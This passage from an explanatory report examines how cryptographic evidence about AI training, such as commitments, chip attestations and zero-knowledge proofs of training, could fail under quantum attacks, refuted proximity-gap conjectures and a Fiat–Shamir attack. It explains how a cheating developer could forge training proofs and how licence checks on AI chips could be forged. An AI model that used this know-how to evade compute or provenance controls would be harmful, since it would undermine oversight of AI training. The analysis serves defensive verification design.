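In 2026, the company can guard against the problem by also committing to the same data with an ordinary hash function, which does not depend on elliptic curves. The proof then has to show that both commitments contain the same data, because otherwise the company could train on one dataset and hash another.

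A loss of secrecy is permanent. The regulator may have passed the proof to others, and a better proof system in 2032 would not change the copies they kept. The novels and the weights stay secret only if those copies still don't reveal them.

A commitment is statistically hiding if even someone with unlimited computing power could learn only a negligible amount about its contents. It is computationally hiding if learning more would require solving a problem that people believe is hard. If the assumption that fails in 2029 is that this problem is hard, the contents are exposed; otherwise they stay safe until that assumption fails too. Statistical hiding needs no such assumption, so no later discovery can undo it.

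### Why a commitment cannot be unconditional in both respects

A small example shows how hiding can survive when binding fails. Take a clock with 11 hours, on which 12 counts as 1. The public values are G = 1 and H = 3. To commit to a number x, the prover picks a random number r and publishes

C = x·G + r·H = x + 3r (mod 11).

If the prover commits to x = 4 with r = 2, it publishes 10. An outsider who sees the 10 learns nothing about x, because every possible x fits with exactly one value of r. For example, x could be 0 with r = 7, or 7 with r = 1.

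The prover can use the same fact to cheat. It can claim that it committed to 7 with r = 1, and the check will pass. Finding that r requires knowing that H is three times G. On a real elliptic curve, G and H are points, and finding the multiple that turns one into the other is the discrete logarithm problem. Anyone who solves it can open old commitments to any number, but still cannot tell which number the prover originally chose.

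No commitment scheme can be both hiding and binding against someone with unlimited computing power. If such a person cannot rule out any dataset of a given size, then each of those datasets must match the commitment with some random number, and a prover with unlimited power could find that number and switch datasets. If the commitment matches only one dataset, someone with unlimited power could find it by trying every dataset with every random number. A designer can make one of the two properties unconditional, but the other must then depend on an assumption.

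Unconditional hiding usually makes sense for records that must last, because a developer can renew the binding before it fails by adding a new commitment and a timestamp, but cannot take back a leaked secret. The elliptic-curve commitments in zkDL, zkLoRA and zkLLMPoT can hide unconditionally if the prover adds a fresh random number to each commitment and masks the other messages in the proof equally well.

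A hash commitment relies on assumptions about the hash function for both hiding and binding, but it is still a useful second commitment because a quantum computer gains far less against a good hash function than against an elliptic curve. The general quantum search method needs roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, so if the commitment contains a 256-bit random number, an attacker still needs about 2^128 steps to test a guess about the data.

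### Making the evidence again in 2032

If the company kept its training records, it can prove the run again with an unbroken proof system. The company needs the original model, the 300 passages, their order, the random seed, the settings and the random numbers inside its commitments. The model takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so everything fits on a memory card. One GPU would need about three days for the new proof at zkLoRA's 2025 speed. The proof can refer to the hash commitment from 2026, so the court does not have to trust the old proof system.

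A company with no hash commitment is in a weaker position, but it may still have a case if the court holds a reliable copy of the finished weights. To cheat, the company would have to find different passages that produce exactly those weights under the declared procedure. Shavit thought it plausible that nobody can do this but left the question open.

Larger models need more storage. The million-step run in the earlier example needed 1,200 terabytes to keep a checkpoint every thousand steps, although a developer whose software gives repeatable results could keep fewer checkpoints and recompute the rest.

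Some companies will no longer have the records. A hospital may have to delete patient notes after a certain time, and a company that made a false claim has a reason to destroy its files. To be able to reopen claims, a regulator therefore has to set a retention period in advance and punish companies that ignore it.

The company could run the training again on protected hardware in 2032 and, with repeatable software, get the same weights, bit for bit. The new attestation would support the provenance claim by showing that training on these passages produces these weights. Because the rerun is a separate event, its attestation could not show when the original run took place, how many operations the original chips performed or what else they did that month.

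Those details may not matter in a copyright case, but they are the main subject of a dispute under a treaty that limits computation. A state that relied on attestations without timestamps could lose its evidence for good in 2029, even if it had kept every file.

### Elliptic curves and the migration deadlines

A large quantum computer could cause the hypothetical 2029 break. In 1994, Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves the discrete logarithm problem quickly. Such a computer could use it to compute a secret signing key from the matching public key.

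Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all use elliptic-curve signatures for attestations, and the certificates contain the public keys. An attacker with a quantum computer could therefore compute the private attestation key of any chip whose certificate it had seen, and in many cases the manufacturer's root key, without opening a server or breaking into a factory.

The same computer would break the binding property of the commitments in zkDL, zkLoRA and zkLLMPoT. It would also affect the version of ZKAudit with a one-time setup, because it could calculate the setup's secret from the numbers the participants published.

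Governments have set dates for replacing such cryptography with post-quantum schemes, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST will disallow quantum-vulnerable public-key cryptography under its standards after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). NIST's final report, published on 27 October 2026, also gives earlier federal milestones of 2030 for agreeing on encryption keys and 2031 for signatures.

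Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that Google aims to finish its own migration in 2029. So the 2032 trial would take place after the US government had planned to stop using the kind of signature on the company's attestation.

A manufacturer can update much of a server's software, but not a check built into the silicon. Ansari describes one proposal for controlling AI chips in which thousands of small circuits on each chip check a licence before letting it work. The circuits can check only elliptic-curve signatures, and the public keys sit in memory that nobody can rewrite. If these signatures stopped being secure, people could forge licences for every such chip, and governments would have to get the chips replaced.

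The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). If the company sent its novels and weights to the rented server over a connection protected only by elliptic curves, an eavesdropper who recorded the traffic could read them in 2029, even if the zero-knowledge proof had perfect hiding.

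### The discoveries of late 2026

The danger may arrive before a quantum computer does. On 2 December 2026 three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their migration immediately.

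Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery the next day. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency's chief technology officer would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. According to Tsai, he told people to assume that the discovery concerns anything that uses elliptic curves or RSA, an older type of public-key cryptography.

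If Prince's advice reflects the discovery, it could break attestation signatures and the elliptic-curve proofs of training at the same time, leaving a developer that relies on both with neither. The developer can timestamp its existing attestations and proofs at almost no cost, without waiting for the details.

Two days before the US announcement, Anthropic published a different result, also found with AI, that concerns some of the replacements. Several post-quantum standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions where certain points are hard to find. One of these standards, ML-DSA, is for signatures, so a future chip could use it to sign attestations. ML-DSA uses lattices with extra algebraic structure, and Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for some problems on lattices of this kind.

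The algorithm does not break the ML-DSA standard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that using it against the weakest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The algorithm matters because, for a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, its running time is about n^(O(log n)), which grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and gains security by adding components, so the speed-up has little effect at the sizes it uses.

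CIRG expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to post-quantum cryptography, because breaking today's elliptic curves would take far fewer quantum resources. It also mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers and target structured lattices. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

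zkDL, zkLoRA and zkLLMPoT do not use lattices, so for them the news only makes one possible replacement less attractive. For attestations, CIRG's advice to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations is easy to apply. A chip could sign each statement twice, once with a lattice scheme and once with a scheme built from hash functions, and a forger would have to break both.

### Failed conjectures behind hash-based proofs

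Proof systems built from hash functions are the other obvious replacement for elliptic curves. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) lists resistance to quantum computers among five key properties of a proof system for AI audits. Hash-based systems can provide this resistance, but part of their theory has recently turned out to be wrong.

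In such a system, the prover turns its data into a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at many more points than are needed to define it, an encoding called a Reed–Solomon code. The prover commits to the list with a Merkle tree, and the verifier looks up random entries to check that they come from a low-degree polynomial. To save work, the verifier combines two lists f and g into f + z·g with a random z and tests only the combination.

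This shortcut depends on a property called a proximity gap. Very roughly, if enough of the combinations are close to valid lists, then f and g must be too, as Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*. Mathematicians had proved this for lists with a moderate number of errors. Designers assumed it also held for lists with many more errors, almost up to the theoretical limit, because they would then need fewer lookups.

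In November 2025, Crites and Stewart's *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* disproved several versions of the proximity gaps conjecture, an assumption that supported the widely used systems FRI, DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR. According to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, three papers refute the conjecture, including one by Ben-Sasson and colleagues.

As a simplified example, suppose the list is twice as long as necessary. Under the old conjecture, each lookup halves a cheat's chance of success, so 128 lookups reduce it to 2^−128. Under the classical proven bound, each lookup multiplies the chance by only about 0.71, so 128 lookups guarantee only that it is at most 2^−64, and the designer needs 256 to guarantee 2^−128.

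A cheating developer that computes its own challenges can keep trying in private. With enough hardware for 6 × 10^24 operations, it could spend about 325,000 operations on each of 2^64 attempts. The refutations do not show that an attack this effective exists, and the true security probably lies between the two figures. But a court in 2032 may not want to rely on a proof whose guarantee depends on which figure is closer to the truth.

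Nearly all hash-based proof systems in production depend on results of this kind and reach their full 128-bit security only if the conjectures hold, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026). In August 2026 the foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, opened a contest in which people use AI agents to produce computer-checked proofs of a stronger security bound for one test problem about Reed–Solomon codes.

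Crites and Stewart suggest minimal changes to rescue the conjectures. They also show that proving the new versions with a small enough error would yield results on a classical question about Reed–Solomon codes, so a proof may be hard to find. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out what is still unknown.

The elliptic-curve systems zkDL, zkLoRA and zkLLMPoT do not depend on these conjectures. Because of the failure, a developer that moved its training proofs to a hash-based system would have to add lookups or accept an unproven margin.

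### The attack on Fiat–Shamir

The last of the recent setbacks concerns Fiat–Shamir, a method that generates the challenges by hashing the prover's messages so that people can check a proof years later. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that security proofs for the method typically treat the hash function as an ideal source of randomness.

Cryptographers already knew of protocols that become unsafe with a real hash function, but those protocols were designed to fail. In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a popular protocol can fail too. Their attack works on a version of GKR, a proof method built from sumchecks, whatever hash function is used.

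The earlier sumcheck example shows why a predictable challenge is dangerous. The true formula was 8x + 2, and a cheating prover needed a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13. If the prover knew that the verifier would pick x = 1, it could send 7x + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 10. Both formulas give 10 at x = 1, so the false one would pass the verifier's check.

A cheating prover normally cannot use this trick with Fiat–Shamir, because changing the formula also changes the hash and therefore the challenge. Khovratovich and colleagues got around this by choosing the program whose result they wanted to prove. Their program contains a copy of the hash function, so it can compute the upcoming challenge as it runs and produce false results whose error disappears at that point.

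They could also take any program and build another that gives the same results on every input, but for which they could "prove" any output they chose. Testing how a training program behaves would therefore not reveal the trick, and an expert would have to read the code or equations.

The attack cannot forge a proof for an ordinary training rule, because such a rule would not normally compute the challenge hash. Among the training systems, Kaizen is close to the vulnerable design because it uses a GKR-style proof and merges the proofs of successive steps. zkLoRA also combines sumchecks with hashed challenges. In zkLLMPoT, the trainer turns the model and the measure into equations, so the auditor must check that the trainer has not hidden a hash function among them.

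Merged proofs are harder to review because the checks the prover must prove include hashing. The system by Akgül and colleagues also hashes the training data inside the proof. A reviewer therefore cannot reject every program that contains a hash function. One defence is to compute the challenges with a hash that takes more sequential steps than the program can perform.

A live verifier avoids the problem. If the company in the example still has its records in 2032, the court can appoint an expert who draws the random numbers while the company proves the run again. Outsiders could not rely on a transcript, since the company and the expert might have agreed on the numbers beforehand, but the court only has to trust its own expert.
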